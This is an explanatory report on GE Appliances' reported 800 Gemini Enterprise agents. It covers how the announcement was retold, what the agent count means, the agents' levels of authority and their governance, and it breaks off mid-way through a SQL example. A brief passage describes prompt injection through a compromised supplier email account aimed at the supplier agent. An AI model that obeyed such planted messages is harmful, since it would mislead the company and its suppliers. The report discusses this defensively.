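# GE Appliances' 800 AI agents in its factories and supply chain

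## The announcement and the company that made it

GE Appliances is a US manufacturer of home appliances, including refrigerators, ranges, dishwashers, washers, dryers and water heaters. On 22 April 2026, at Google Cloud's conference in Las Vegas, GE Appliances (2026) announced that it had deployed more than 800 AI agents across its manufacturing, logistics and supply chain operations. An AI agent here means software built on a language model that works through a task with tools or data and delivers a result or takes an action. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text, so people can give it questions and instructions in ordinary words. The company deployed the agents with Gemini Enterprise, a Google Cloud product for building, running and governing agents.

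The news circulated again in September 2026 as a story about 800 agents running a factory floor, with back orders down 25% and faster defect detection. A back order is an accepted order that the seller cannot yet fill because the item is out of stock. Most of the September version comes from the April announcement, but it misattributes some details. The 25% figure, for instance, comes from one agent that handles messages with suppliers and is not used on an assembly line.

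### GE Appliances

General Electric no longer owns GE Appliances. In January 2016 it agreed to sell the business to Qingdao Haier, a Chinese manufacturer, for $5.4 billion, with Haier continuing to use the GE Appliances brand (GE, 2016). The sale closed on 6 June for $5.6 billion, which included about $200 million extra for increased working capital (GE, 2016).

The company is headquartered in Louisville, Kentucky, and has about 15,500 employees in the United States. More than half work at Appliance Park in Louisville, where 8,500 people design and build appliances or support the corporate side, according to GE Appliances' *U.S. and Global Operations*. ABC News' *GE Appliances moves some production from China to Kentucky with $490M investment*, an Associated Press story from June 2025, lists five plants there and others in South Carolina, Alabama, Georgia, Tennessee and Connecticut. NPR's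 *'It can outthink me'*, a report from the company's plant in LaFayette, Georgia, counts nine major appliance plants, while GE Appliances' *Built For America* counts 11 "manufacturing plants and microfactories". The microfactories, small sites for short production runs, probably account for the difference.

Outside those plants, the company runs 14 US distribution centres, six call centres and two inbound logistics centres. It also contracts with other manufacturers, some in China, for products it lacks the capacity to make. Much of what "manufacturing, logistics and supply chain" covers is therefore offices and warehouses.

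GE Appliances also has a large business in service parts, which are spare parts, such as door gaskets and pumps, sold for repairing appliances. Its Parts team coordinates with more than 700 suppliers, oversees the shipment of about 27 million parts and accessories a year, and keeps parts available for at least seven years after a model goes out of production. The company describes its Supplier Collaboration Agent, the source of the 25% figure, in the context of this business.

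### The release of 22 April

The April document is a press release of about two pages. Its subtitle describes GE Appliances as "democratizing" AI by giving it to the people closest to the work, and the two parts of Gemini Enterprise fit that theme. Technical staff use the Agent Platform to build and govern custom agents. The Gemini Enterprise app lets all other employees make low-code or no-code agents by filling in forms or describing the task in words, with little or no programming.

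GE Appliances added Gemini Enterprise to Brilliant Factory, its data platform, which tracks production, workforce activity and part genealogy (which parts, from which batch, went into which appliance) across its lines, shifts and plants. For logistics, it built the Quality Insights Assistant, which looks for visual patterns in customer feedback that point to defects. For the supply chain, it has the Supplier Collaboration Agent, which it introduced in 2025, before the release.

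Some of the claims come with a number and some do not, and it helps to see them next to each other.

| Claim in the release | Figure | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents deployed | More than 800 | How many work in the plants, and how many people use them |
| Suppliers that the Supplier Collaboration Agent deals with | More than 600 | How many messages it handles without a person |
| Fewer back orders | 25% | The starting level, the period, and any other cause |
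| Faster analysis of shift data | "Minutes rather than hours" | A measured time before and after |
| Improvement opportunities in logistics and internal operations | "Millions of dollars" | The amount, and how much of it the company has collected |
| Less downtime (time in which a machine or line that should be running is stopped) | None | Any measure at all; the word is "significantly" |
| Defects caught sooner, better product quality | None | How much sooner, and for which defects |
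| Faster decisions, greater efficiency | None | What the company measured, if anything |

Most of the firm numbers describe size, such as 800 agents, 600 suppliers, 700 suppliers of service parts, and 27 million parts and accessories shipped in a year. Only the 25% describes a result, and it has nothing to do with making appliances. For the factories, the nearest thing to a measurement is "minutes rather than hours", and the claims that would interest a plant manager most, about downtime and quality, have no figures. Tarre (2026), in *GE Appliances rolls out 800 AI agents across operations*, noted that the company also gave no precise amount for the "millions of dollars", but still counted the supplier figures among the clearer results in an announcement of this sort. That seems fair, since many corporate AI announcements offer less.

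The announcement also leaves Gemini Enterprise's role unclear. In the opening paragraph, GE Appliances deploys all 800-odd agents with it, but further down Mandar Deo, the company's chief digital officer, says that hundreds of agents are already in use and that his team is "accelerating" the change with Gemini Enterprise. The Agent Platform was also new that day. *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26* (Kurian, 2026), the keynote by Google Cloud's chief executive, introduced it as a combination of new features with the best of Vertex AI, Google's existing toolkit for developers. Agents already at work on 22 April therefore presumably came from the app, from early access to the platform, or from older tools that Google has since folded into it. GE Appliances does not name the product behind its 2025 supplier agent.

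### From April to November

The trade press quickly covered the release. Tarre's article appeared on the website IT Brief on 23 April, and *GE Appliances Expands Factory AI With 800 Gemini Enterprise Agents* (Moore, 2026) summarised the release for *Assembly* magazine on 13 May. Both articles stay close to the company's text.

The company was in the news again in September. NPR published its report from LaFayette on 1 September, and a day later GE Appliances (2026) announced a $1 billion investment in Appliance Park. PYMNTS, which covers payments and business technology, followed in the first days of the month with *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*. Its account of the agents repeats the April release, including the quotations from Deo and from Marcia Brey, the vice president of logistics. PYMNTS attributes these to the company's "announcement" without dating it, so a reader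 could easily have taken a four-month-old press release for fresh news. The 800 agents, the 600 suppliers and the 25% were all public on 22 April, and the article has no later figure for any of them.

For the NPR report, a reporter went to the plant and talked to Tony Gabbert, who directs manufacturing operations there, and Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing. They described cameras and sensors that catch assembly mistakes, and AI-written reports that tell plant managers where the problems are. The NPR report is some evidence that the factories use AI, since it draws on a reporter's visit as well as on managers who have a stake in the answer. It does not mention Google, 800 agents or back orders, so it does not confirm the April numbers. Part of what NPR described is also older than the agents, because GE Appliances has been working on collecting factory data through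 cameras and sensors for more than a decade.

On 5 November, the trade magazine *IndustryWeek* published a further article. *GE Appliances Created a Virtual Maker Space for AI* (Scimeca, 2026) describes how the company encourages employees to experiment freely with tools for creating AI, much as people in a maker space share tools and build what they like. This fits the April account of agents built by many people, and it affects how to interpret the count of 800.

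### What changed in the retelling

The PYMNTS headline is wrong in two ways. "Factory floor" is too narrow, because the agents are spread over manufacturing, logistics and the supply chain, as the article's first paragraph correctly says. "Run" is too strong. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, runs a machine on an assembly line and reports its state, and GE Appliances does not claim in the release that any agent sends commands to a PLC. The factory agents the company describes summarise shift data and help employees find out why a line is doing badly.

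In the body of its article, PYMNTS correctly attributes the 25% drop in back orders to "one agent alone". But in the closing paragraphs it presents fewer back orders, faster defect detection and less downtime together as the case for having 800 agents "across a factory floor". Anyone who reads only the headline and the ending will think that 800 factory agents cut back orders by a quarter.

PYMNTS also wrongly reports that the parts team ships roughly 27 million parts a year to more than 700 suppliers. The suppliers provide the parts, and GE Appliances coordinates with them and oversees the shipments. Moore, working from the same release four months earlier, reported the two facts separately and correctly.

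A less obvious change is PYMNTS's claim that the system for flagging quality problems also feeds decisions about how much to produce, how to staff a shift and how much stock to hold. None of that is in the April release. Some of it resembles what NPR had just reported, that GE Appliances has started using AI to optimise staffing and also uses it to forecast demand, but NPR did not connect either use with the Google agents. PYMNTS names no source for the connection. It may be true, but it is a bigger claim than any the company made in April, because software that helps decide who works where has more influence than software that summarises a shift.

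PYMNTS reports that the company has invested more than $3.5 billion in US manufacturing since 2016, while the figure in the April release is more than $2 billion. The company profile at the end of the release was probably out of date, since ABC News had already reported the $3.5 billion figure in June 2025.

### A customer story, and who gains from it

The April release is a customer story, in which a vendor presents a buyer of its product as proof that the product works. Google Cloud (2026) distributed it on PR Newswire under its own name. It quotes Deo and Brey of GE Appliances and Matt Renner, Google Cloud's president and chief revenue officer, who calls GE Appliances a model for others. It quotes no suppliers or production-line workers, and neither do the later retellings by Tarre, Moore and PYMNTS.

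More than 32,000 people attended the conference, according to Capacity's *Google Cloud declares the pilot era over* (2026). Kurian told them that the experimentation phase was over and that the task now was to move AI into production across the whole enterprise. Google therefore has an interest in publicising customers that have already done so. Kurian's keynote lists many of them, with one line on GE Appliances. It gives agent counts for several others too, including more than 1,000 at the cruise company Virgin Voyages and thousands at the advertising group WPP. Google Cloud (2026) did the same in October 2026, when it announced that Orange Spain, a telecoms operator, would deploy over 1,000 agents. Such counts are useful to a vendor because they rise with each new agent, regardless of how much work it does.

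TechTarget's *Merck, Home Depot tap Gemini Enterprise for AI agent development* compares Google's new platform with similar products from Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow and Salesforce. It quotes Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, who saw "a number of minimally differentiated platforms" and doubted that the new features would determine where new customers sign up. When products look alike, a well-known customer is useful to Google, especially a manufacturer. According to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026), Google Cloud's core industries for agents are financial services, retail, healthcare, and media and telecoms, which made GE Appliances and Tata Steel notable as reference customers from manufacturing.

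The documents are less clear about what GE Appliances gains from the publicity. The release discloses no contract terms, so it is unclear whether the publicity came with a discount or help from Google's engineers. But the company presents itself as a leading American manufacturer and competes with imports from lower-wage countries, and Good told NPR that AI is part of what enables it to manufacture in the United States. A reputation for advanced factories would help it make that case, perhaps especially because its owner is Chinese.

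Other vendors have also featured GE Appliances as a customer. Salesforce's *GE Appliances switches on instant, personalized service with Agentforce* (October 2025) describes it as a customer for Salesforce's own agents, which help consumers solve problems with their appliances. That story also includes a 25% figure, but it is for customer service and is unrelated to the back orders.

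## What the 800 agents are and what they may do

Google and Salesforce both call the software they supplied to GE Appliances "agents." The word covers programs ranging from one that writes the same summary every morning to one that corresponds with another company unsupervised. The significance of the 800 agents depends on where most of them fall in that range and on what GE Appliances lets them do without human approval.

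### What counts as an agent

An AI agent uses tools to carry a task through to a result or an action. A tool is any other program the language model can use, such as a database search or an email system. Suppose a supplier writes to ask whether an order for door gaskets still stands. An agent would read the message, find the order and write a reply. If the supplier had left out the order number, the agent might search by part and date instead, even though nobody had programmed that step.

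An assistant would explain how to find the order and leave the searching and writing to a person. M4S News, a manufacturing website that ran a version of an engineering.com interview with Marcia Brey, GE Appliances' vice president of logistics, makes the same distinction. It says assistants help people think faster, while agents do defined pieces of work inside an existing workflow.

Agents are also easy to confuse with older kinds of automation. A fixed script follows the same rules every time and goes wrong when the input doesn't fit them. A dashboard displays figures for people to interpret. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements without a language model. At the LaFayette plant, NPR saw robots attaching glass cooktops to metal frames and autonomous vehicles delivering parts, but GE Appliances has not linked either to the 800 agents.

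Saved prompts are harder to classify. A supervisor might save a written instruction that tells a language model to summarize a shift's data. This is an assistant with a stored question if the supervisor has to paste in the data each time, but it barely meets the definition of an agent if the software fetches the data and sends out the summary after every shift. Google calls the simpler version a "Skill", which Kurian described in his April keynote as a shortcut for repetitive tasks. Agents in the Gemini Enterprise app, by contrast, can run on a schedule or start when something triggers them. GE Appliances has not said whether it counts saved prompts as agents, but a company that did could reach 800 quickly.

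A bot that answers suppliers is an agent if it interprets free-form messages and looks up the answers. If it only detects the words "order status" and returns a standard reply, it is a script. GE Appliances' Supplier Collaboration Agent is probably an agent in this sense, but the company has not explained how it works.

The line cameras in LaFayette probably fail the test for being an agent. When a camera spots the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music to summon help. That most likely takes only image recognition and a fixed rule, with no language model working through a task. Whether software is an agent therefore doesn't determine whether it has direct control over a production line.

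Many developers call a system an agent only if the model itself chooses the next step. Google uses the term more loosely, since its platform also lets builders set fixed paths for agents to follow in critical work such as compliance. Fixed paths are sensible for such work, but they make an agent more like a script. Under the stricter definition, GE Appliances would probably have fewer than 800 agents, perhaps far fewer.

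### Two ways to build an agent

A developer on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform can write an agent in code with Google's Agent Developer Kit or describe it in ordinary language in Agent Studio, a low-code tool. With the kit, the developer can lay out as a graph how several agents pass work to each other. The developer chooses a model from Google or another company, such as Anthropic, and connects it to company systems, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The platform can test the agent on thousands of made-up conversations before release and keep scoring its work afterwards to show whether quality is slipping.

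In the Gemini Enterprise app, Agent Designer lets any employee create an agent by describing a task, connecting a source of data, and choosing a schedule or a trigger. It then displays the agent as a flowchart, which the employee can inspect, test and approve. Some agents can work for long periods in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and write their own code as they work. An inbox sorts their activity into finished work, errors and requests for a person's input. Google Cloud was promoting this no-code approach before the April conference. When it introduced Gemini Enterprise, it described a workbench in which any user, "from marketing to finance", could direct agents.

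The two routes probably produce different agents. A parts planner knows which suppliers always ship late and which delays matter, and can build that knowledge into an agent without explaining it to a programmer. But the planner is less likely to check what happens when a column of data is missing or two suppliers use the same part number. Developers are better at such testing but know less about the work. GE Appliances has not said how many of its agents came from each route.

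### From an employee's idea to a running agent

Brey says in M4S News that AI adoption at GE Appliances grew through people who were willing to try the tools, break them and find out where they helped, rather than from a single announced strategy. They first used AI individually, much like an advanced search tool, and agents that do defined pieces of work came later. "It's a tool, not a magic bean," Brey said. Scimeca's article on the virtual maker space adds that considering the problem before the tool led to solutions the company could scale up.

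These accounts and the features of Google's app suggest a likely path for how an agent develops. An employee notices a recurring problem, such as a shift meeting that starts with everyone looking for figures, and tries an assistant on it. If that helps, the employee describes the task in Agent Designer, connects the production data, tests the agent on a few past shifts and sets it to run before each meeting. Colleagues ask for copies, and eventually someone has to decide whether the agent is still one person's experiment or a tool the plant relies on.

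GE Appliances has said little about who makes that decision. McKeon reports in *How Colgate-Palmolive became the model for enterprise AI adoption* that Colgate-Palmolive, the consumer goods company, also let its whole workforce build AI assistants and has a process for employees who want to share theirs with a small or larger group. GE Appliances may well have a similar process, but it has not described one.

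GE Appliances employees probably have a lot of freedom to build agents within limits that the company's Digital Technology team sets. M4S News claims that the company "proves" hundreds of agents can run shop-floor operations without centralised control. That is doubtful, because Gemini Enterprise is itself a central system for managing agents, and the Digital Technology team is responsible for the underlying data. The website is also not very careful, since its editor's comment on the story is about certifications, which the story never mentions.

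GE Appliances makes larger changes to its plants more slowly. In *Bill Good on Using AI to Transform U.S. Manufacturing and Workforce Productivity* (Moore, 2026), Bill Good, the vice president of manufacturing, says the company first tries a new technology in one work cell, then on one line, then across a value stream (all the steps that turn materials into a product), and then in a whole plant. The company extends the technology to other plants only after it has shown a return on the investment. Good was asked about new technologies such as AI, but the method suits cameras and machinery better than a no-code agent, which costs very little to try.

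### What the number 800 measures

GE Appliances has about 15,500 US employees, so 800 agents is roughly one for every 19 people. The count doesn't show how many employees use them. It could be about 5% of the workforce if each agent serves only the person who made it, or nearly everyone, with several agents each, if each agent serves a whole department.

GE Appliances has deployed 800 agents, but it has not said how many are used every day or how many are near-duplicates. If each of the nine major plants ran three shifts, and each shift had its own copy of a summary agent, one idea would produce 27 agents, and thirty such ideas would produce 810. Copying a useful agent is fine, but putting 30 ideas into wide use is a very different achievement from having 800 separate ones.

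GE Appliances described only a few systems in April, and not all of them are clearly agents. The live view of the production lines sounds like a dashboard, and software that only answers questions about production data is an assistant rather than an agent.

The industry calls relabelling ordinary chatbots and scripts as agents "agent washing". Nothing published shows that GE Appliances has done this, and at least the supplier agent appears to do real work. But the company has not published how it counts agents, so outsiders cannot rule out a milder version, in which the total includes some assistants and saved prompts.

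Colgate-Palmolive offers a rough guide to how many people each agent might serve. Thousands of its employees built assistants, most of them for one person or a small group and about 10% for entire business lines. The company's head of AI gave these figures at an event held by Retool, the software vendor that employs McKeon. If the same split applied at GE Appliances, about 80 of the 800 agents would serve a whole part of the business, though Colgate-Palmolive's experience with assistants may not carry over to agents in factories.

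Other companies publish more informative numbers. Kurian said in his keynote that the accounting firm KPMG had just over a hundred agents in its first month and that 90% of its employees used Gemini Enterprise, which is a better measure of how far the technology has spread. Intel, which also uses Gemini and lets employees build agents, wants a stricter test than usage. Its chief information officer, Cynthia Stoddard, told Chowdhary in *'Don't just layer chatbots onto existing processes'* that what matters is whether the technology changes how work gets done. Intel therefore tracks return on investment, the time a process takes, and the time needed to bring a product to market, none of which can be measured by counting agents.

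### How much authority the agents have

An agent's power depends on what it may do before a person reviews its work. A scale of five levels helps describe this. At the first level, an agent may only read and summarise. At the second, it may suggest a cause or a course of action. At the third, it may draft a message or an order for a person to approve. At the fourth, it may send the message or make an entry in a business system without approval. At the fifth, it may stop a machine or adjust its settings.

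An agent's mistakes tend to do more harm the more it is allowed to do. A wrong summary wastes part of a meeting, while a wrong message to a supplier can delay a delivery. A wrong machine setting can spoil a batch of products or injure someone.

The table lists each system that GE Appliances or its vendors have publicly described, including some that are not agents or are not among the 800.

| System | Highest rung with public evidence | What is unknown |
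|---|---|---|
| Shift summaries and questions to production data | Read, and probably recommend | Whether any of these agents can order a repair or change a schedule |
| AI reports for plant managers | Recommend | Whether they come from the Google agents |
| Step-by-step repair guidance for operators | Recommend | How many machines it covers |
| Quality Insights Assistant | Read, perhaps recommend | Whether it counts towards the 800 |
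| Supplier Collaboration Agent | Probably send | Whether a person checks its messages, and whether it can alter an order |
| Customer-service agents from Salesforce | Send | How often they give wrong answers |
| Line cameras | Change a machine, by stopping part of the line | What software they use; they are probably not agents |
| Self-adjusting equipment | None yet; it is an aim | Whether any plant is testing it |

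Most of the factory systems have limited autonomy. When the data shows that a motor is running hot, for example, the AI flags it and the plant schedules the repair, so a person still decides whether to stop the machine. Good told Moore that nobody can expect an operator to remember the fix for a fault that happens once a year, so an AI assistant guides the operator through the repair, drawing on what happened last time.

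The Supplier Collaboration Agent probably has more autonomy. GE Appliances says it "automated order status inquiries" and freed the team for other work, which would be hard if someone had to approve every message. But passing on an order's status takes much less authority than changing its quantity or delivery date, and the company has not said the agent can change either.

No published account describes a GE Appliances agent at the top level, but Good would like AI to get there. In March 2026 he outlined to Moore a plan for a closed loop, in which equipment diagnoses itself, makes adjustments and optimises its own performance while an operator oversees it and steps in when necessary. In a closed loop, the system measures the effect of each adjustment and uses the result to make the next one.

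Good gave the example of making the inside of a refrigerator, for which a machine heats a flat sheet of plastic and moulds it. An operator now adjusts the heaters through the machine's programmable logic controller (PLC) to keep the plastic evenly thick and free of weak spots. A closed loop would measure the thickness and adjust the heaters automatically. It wouldn't have to involve a language model, since factories have used automatic controllers for decades. If GE Appliances did use one, the model could propose a temperature and the PLC could reject anything outside fixed limits. Good was describing what "you can create", and he gave no specific machine or date.

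It is also uncertain how much protection a watching operator provides. Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, warned in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that people who have to approve every step eventually tire and approve without checking. He has a commercial interest, since Amazon had just announced a product meant to keep agents within set rules, but the problem is familiar. An agent officially limited to drafting may in practice send its drafts unreviewed, because the person who approves them has stopped reading them.

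### The separate customer-service agents

The clearest examples of agents acting on their own at GE Appliances are outside the factories. The company built these agents with Salesforce's Agentforce software for Bodewell, an appliance-care service it launched in 2024. In an example from Salesforce, a consumer signs in about an oven that won't heat and confirms the model, and the agent finds the right troubleshooting steps. If someone asks about an order, the agent looks it up and replies with a tracking link. If a delivery is damaged, the agent checks whether the office is open and offers to connect the consumer to a person.

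A second agent, for sales, can add items to a shopping cart and generate return labels. Agentforce also briefs repair technicians before a visit and estimates the cost of a repair from similar past cases. If replacing the appliance makes more sense, it prepares an offer for the technician to share with the consumer.

The first Salesforce agent took seven weeks to launch, with help from the consultancy Neuraflash. Salesforce attributes the speed to GE Appliances having already combined its customer data, and lists 40 further uses in preparation. The two projects share some infrastructure, because Google's cloud also stores data for the customer-service system. But GE Appliances ties the 800 agents to Gemini Enterprise, so the Salesforce agents are presumably not among them.

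Salesforce reports that the service agent has resolved more than 25% of consumer requests without a person. This figure is unrelated to back orders. It also doesn't show what counts as "resolved", and a consumer who gives up and closes the chat can look much like one who has fixed the oven.

### Governing several hundred agents

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said at Google's April conference that customers used to ask whether they could build an agent and now ask how to manage thousands of them, according to the research firm Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026: The End Of The AI Pilot Era*. GE Appliances, with 800 agents, is close to having the same problem.

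Each agent needs its own identity so that the company can tell which one looked at a file or sent a message. After a mistake, logs let the company reconstruct what happened. Each agent also needs permissions that cover only its task, which are hard to set when employees build the agents. Brilliant Factory holds data about workers as well as machines. If a supervisor shares an agent that has the supervisor's own access, the colleague who receives it may be able to see records about other workers.

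Somebody also has to own each agent and eventually retire it. Otherwise, when an employee changes jobs and the production line switches to a new model, the agent can keep sending a daily summary based on a table that nobody updates. One forgotten agent hardly matters, but a company with hundreds of agents could end up with many forgotten ones.

Google's platform covers much of this. Agent Registry lists an organisation's agents and tools in one place, and Agent Identity gives each agent a unique cryptographic ID and a set of permissions. Agent Gateway enforces company rules whenever an agent exchanges data with another system. The platform also logs each handoff between agents and tools, and flags suspicious behaviour. Kurian's list of governance features includes nothing specifically for assigning owners to agents or retiring them, so customers probably have to do both themselves.

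The gateway also screens for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a message or document. The risk is greatest for agents that read text from outside the company. The Supplier Collaboration Agent exchanges messages with more than 600 businesses, and an attacker who broke into one supplier's email account could try to mislead the agent by sending it messages from that account.

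Google offers these features, but GE Appliances has not said which it uses. Forrester noted in April that Agent Identity was generally available but that most other components were still in preview, meaning that customers could try them before Google had finished them. GE Appliances must therefore have relied largely on older controls for the agents already at work by then. A large manufacturer might want controls like those Stoddard describes at Intel, which limits what data people and agents can reach, controls connections through MCP and monitors access in real time. Intel also expects employees to understand the limits, because technology alone is not enough.

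The most relevant official advice for agents that get close to machinery is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software, such as PLCs, that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, particularly essential public services. A dishwasher plant is not its main focus, but the control equipment is much the same.

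The agencies ask operators to understand AI's particular risks and assess whether the business needs it before they install it. CISA and its partners also want clear governance, a human in the loop and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. They warn of models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. Drift could easily affect a model like the one in Good's refrigerator example. If it learned to set the heaters with one supplier's plastic, it might slowly get worse after a change of material, with no single failure to alert the operator. Regular checks against measured thickness would catch that if somebody had the job of doing them and the authority to switch the model off.

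## How agents read the factory's production data

A check like that requires measurements, as does anything an agent tells a plant manager about a shift. GE Appliances stores these measurements in Brilliant Factory, its data platform, to which it added Gemini Enterprise. The platform is about ten years old, so it already did part of what the company now attributes to AI.

### From the machine to the screen

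The programmable logic controller (PLC) on a stamping press tracks the machine's state so that it can time each stroke and stop the press when something jams. Brilliant Factory can copy that state, which includes whether the press is running, idle or stopped, a fault code and a count of parts. Bill Good told Moore (2026), in *Bill Good on Automation, Digitization and Building the No. 1 U.S. Appliance*, that GE Appliances reads its PLCs in real time. The company wanted data on every process in a plant, including assembly lines, stamping presses and injection presses.

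Other equipment also records data. *2024 Assembly Plant of the Year* (Weber, 2024) describes electric screwdrivers at the Louisville dishwasher plant that measure how hard and how far they turn each screw. At the end of the line, test equipment checks every dishwasher for leaks and electrical faults, 40 at a time.

Workers also supply data. A worker with a problem pulls an andon cord to call for help, and the system records the pull and the length of any stoppage. At the refrigerator plant in Decatur, Alabama, team leaders typed in production and quality figures every hour, according to Weber's *2019 Assembly Plant of the Year*. Typed figures are probably less reliable than those from a PLC, since a busy team leader may round them or enter them late.

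The records are much more useful when linked. The time and workstation link a screwdriver reading to a stoppage, and an appliance's serial number links its test result to its part genealogy. With the serial numbers, an engineer can check whether the dishwashers that leaked all had seals from one batch, instead of knowing only that leaks rose on the day some new seals arrived.

From headquarters in Louisville, Good can use dashboards to see which machines are down, how many appliances have gone for repair and what the scrapped parts are costing at each of the nine major plants, down to the workstation. Good told NPR that he used to call a plant manager and ask how the plant was running, but now he asks, "Why are you running so poorly?"

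### Ten years of dashboards

The name "Brilliant Factory" comes from General Electric. In 2014, two years before the sale to Haier, GE's *A Brilliant Factory with 2020 Vision* set out a plan for a common software platform to connect all of a manufacturer's data systems. Good dates GE Appliances' own effort to 2016. The company started in its plants and later extended the effort to freight, consumer deliveries and suppliers.

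By November 2018, Decatur's plant manager, Renee Story, could see much of this on a phone, including the production rate, maintenance data and which workers were absent, she told Sprovieri (2018) in *Manufacturing Is Cool at GE Appliances' Refrigerator Factory*. A year later, the plant had replaced the whiteboards along its main lines with 55-inch touchscreens, and a $1 million network upgrade had brought WiFi to the whole factory floor. Good said in a company announcement, ManufacturingTomorrow's *Reinventing U.S. Manufacturing* (2020), that staff could monitor the lines from anywhere. Assembly Magazine's *GE Appliances Graduates First Engineer From New Industry 4.0 Development Program* (2021) still described Brilliant Factory as a data visualisation tool and said trainee engineers were adding features to it every week.

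The best evidence that the dashboards helped comes from the dishwasher plant. Its manager, Tim Vibbert, told Weber in 2024 that supervisors could trace "lost starts" to the second and rank their causes. A lost start is apparently a moment when the line should have begun another dishwasher and didn't. Vibbert said this tracking had raised assembly output by more than three points in two years and more than six points in four. It is hard to know how much of the increase came from using the data, because the plant also installed new lines and many more robots in those years, and Vibbert credited operators' own suggestions with a 3% gain in a single year.

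These gains came before GE Appliances announced its Gemini agents. The company attributes the reduction in downtime it claimed in April to a live view of line yields and equipment health, which is close to what Story had in 2018. The agents may have cut downtime further, but the company has not separated their effect from that of the dashboards.

Google was also involved before the agents were introduced. By 2024, quality engineers at the dishwasher plant were using Google Cloud to monitor how well the electric screwdrivers worked. Weber calls this AI but does not mention a language model, and ordinary statistics could detect a screwdriver that has started to under-tighten screws.

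### Warnings and forecasts

The hot-motor warning that NPR described is an example of predictive maintenance, which means repairing a machine just before it is likely to fail. The warning needs only a temperature sensor and software to compare the reading with a limit, not a language model. Decatur was doing much the same in 2019, with vibration sensors on the motors and gearboxes of its key equipment. When the vibration passed a set level, the system automatically produced a report alerting staff to possible trouble with bearings, alignment, lubrication or loose parts.

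The limit is hard to choose because setting it too low causes so many false alarms that the maintenance team stops responding, while setting it too high means the warning comes after the damage. More advanced systems learn a machine's normal pattern from its history and flag departures from it, which again is a job for statistics or conventional machine learning. GE Aerospace's *GE Aviation Opens New Brilliant Factory* claims that sensor data on GE's own platform helped cut unplanned downtime by "up to 20 percent". The figure comes from GE's aviation business, and "up to" usually means the best case, but it suggests how much a plant might gain without agents.

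A language model could help after the alarm. It could read old repair notes, find that the same motor overheated last March because of a worn bearing, check that the plant has a spare and suggest doing the repair during the next planned stop. NPR did not report what kind of AI GE Appliances uses for the warnings, and Good's description fits the older methods just as well.

GE Appliances also uses AI to forecast demand, which lets it decide late which products to make in a given week. Forecasting software normally estimates orders for each model from past sales, the season and planned promotions. Planners then compare the estimate with stock and with what the plant can build. A language model might explain a forecast or account for news that the sales history can't reflect, but the arithmetic doesn't require one.

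A late decision is useful only if the factory can act on it. Decatur's warehouse held three days of stock in 2019, which left little room for building the wrong refrigerators. When hurricanes in late 2017 caused a surge in demand for smaller models, the plant could respond because it had already set up its third shift to switch between products. The dishwasher plant has since added a line that can build with either plastic or steel tubs. GE Appliances has not published how accurate its forecasts are, or whether they have become more accurate since it adopted AI.

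### Shift summaries and repair guidance

Shift summaries are a better use of language models. According to M4S News, teams at GE Appliances used to spend the first 30 to 45 minutes of shift meetings gathering data from maintenance logs, production schedules, quality reports and staffing records. Now the agents gather this data, so the team can start on the problem straight away.

This is a little puzzling, since managers had live figures on their phones years earlier. The most likely explanation is that a dashboard can show that a line stopped at 10:40 for six minutes but is bad at showing why. The reason might be in a mechanic's note or a message about a late delivery. Each person words these differently, which gives a language model an advantage over a fixed report.

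The April release and M4S News also differ on the time saved. The release gives "minutes rather than hours", while M4S News describes a saving of 45 minutes at most. Perhaps the hours include analysis that engineers did after the meeting. Without a timed comparison, both figures are best read as staff impressions of a real improvement.

M4S News also reports that the agents work with the company's existing manufacturing execution systems, which schedule and record production, without custom software to connect them. This was probably harder than it sounds, because GE Appliances put Gemini Enterprise inside a platform that its engineers had spent years connecting to machines and test equipment. A manufacturer without such a platform would have to build those connections first.

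Repair guidance uses text in a similar way. Good compared it to looking up a repair on YouTube, and some of the guidance is video. Such systems usually search manuals and past repair records for cases that resemble the current fault, then give the closest ones to a language model, which turns them into instructions. "Feeder jammed" and "parts stuck at infeed" may describe the same fault, and a language model can often match them where a keyword search would not.

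The guidance can only be as good as those records. If the last mechanic wrote only "fixed", the agent has nothing to pass on. If the mechanic reset a sensor and the real fault cleared by itself, the agent may recommend the useless reset for years. Instructions that omit disconnecting the power could injure someone, so plant managers would want safety steps that the model can't alter.

Good told NPR that AI has narrowed the gap between veterans and people with five years on the job, and added, "It can outthink me." Good has worked in manufacturing for nearly 40 years, so this opinion carries some weight. Good also told Moore that trained maintenance workers are hard to find, which gives the company a strong reason to want such help. But GE Appliances has not published repair times with and without the guidance, or how often the first suggested fix works.

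### Asking the data a question

GE Appliances claims that employees can "talk" to production data without help from data specialists. It has not explained how, but most such systems work the same way. An employee types a question, and the software sends it to a language model along with a description of the database's tables, what their columns mean and how the tables connect. The model writes a query, which is an instruction in a database language such as SQL. The database runs the query and returns rows of figures, and the model puts them into a sentence.

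The model therefore doesn't need to store production data or do the counting. This is a good division of labour because databases count reliably and language models are good at interpreting questions. Most of the risk is that the model will turn a question into the wrong query or explain the resulting figures incorrectly.

In an invented example, a dishwasher line builds 100 machines an hour from 7:00 to 15:00. Before 11:00, 388 of 400 machines pass their tests the first time, a line yield of 97%. After 11:00, only 352 of 400 pass, a yield of 88%. Leaks account for the difference, rising from 4 before 11:00 to 40 after.

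The incoming team, working by hand, sees the drop in the hourly figures on the dashboard. Someone checks the test results and finds the leaks. Someone else asks maintenance about the test equipment, which is working normally. The staffing record shows that a different worker took over fitting the pump seals at 11:00. Then the person who supplies the line mentions that a new batch of seals arrived at about the same time. After 40 minutes, the team has two possible causes for the leaks.

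With an agent, the team arrives to find a summary that already describes the drop and the leaks. A supervisor asks whether the leaks after 11:00 depend on the batch of seals, and the model writes something like this:

```
SELECT g.batch,
       COUNT(*) AS built,
       SUM(CASE WHEN t.leak_test = 'fail'
                THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS leaks
FROM first_test AS t
JOIN part_genealogy AS g
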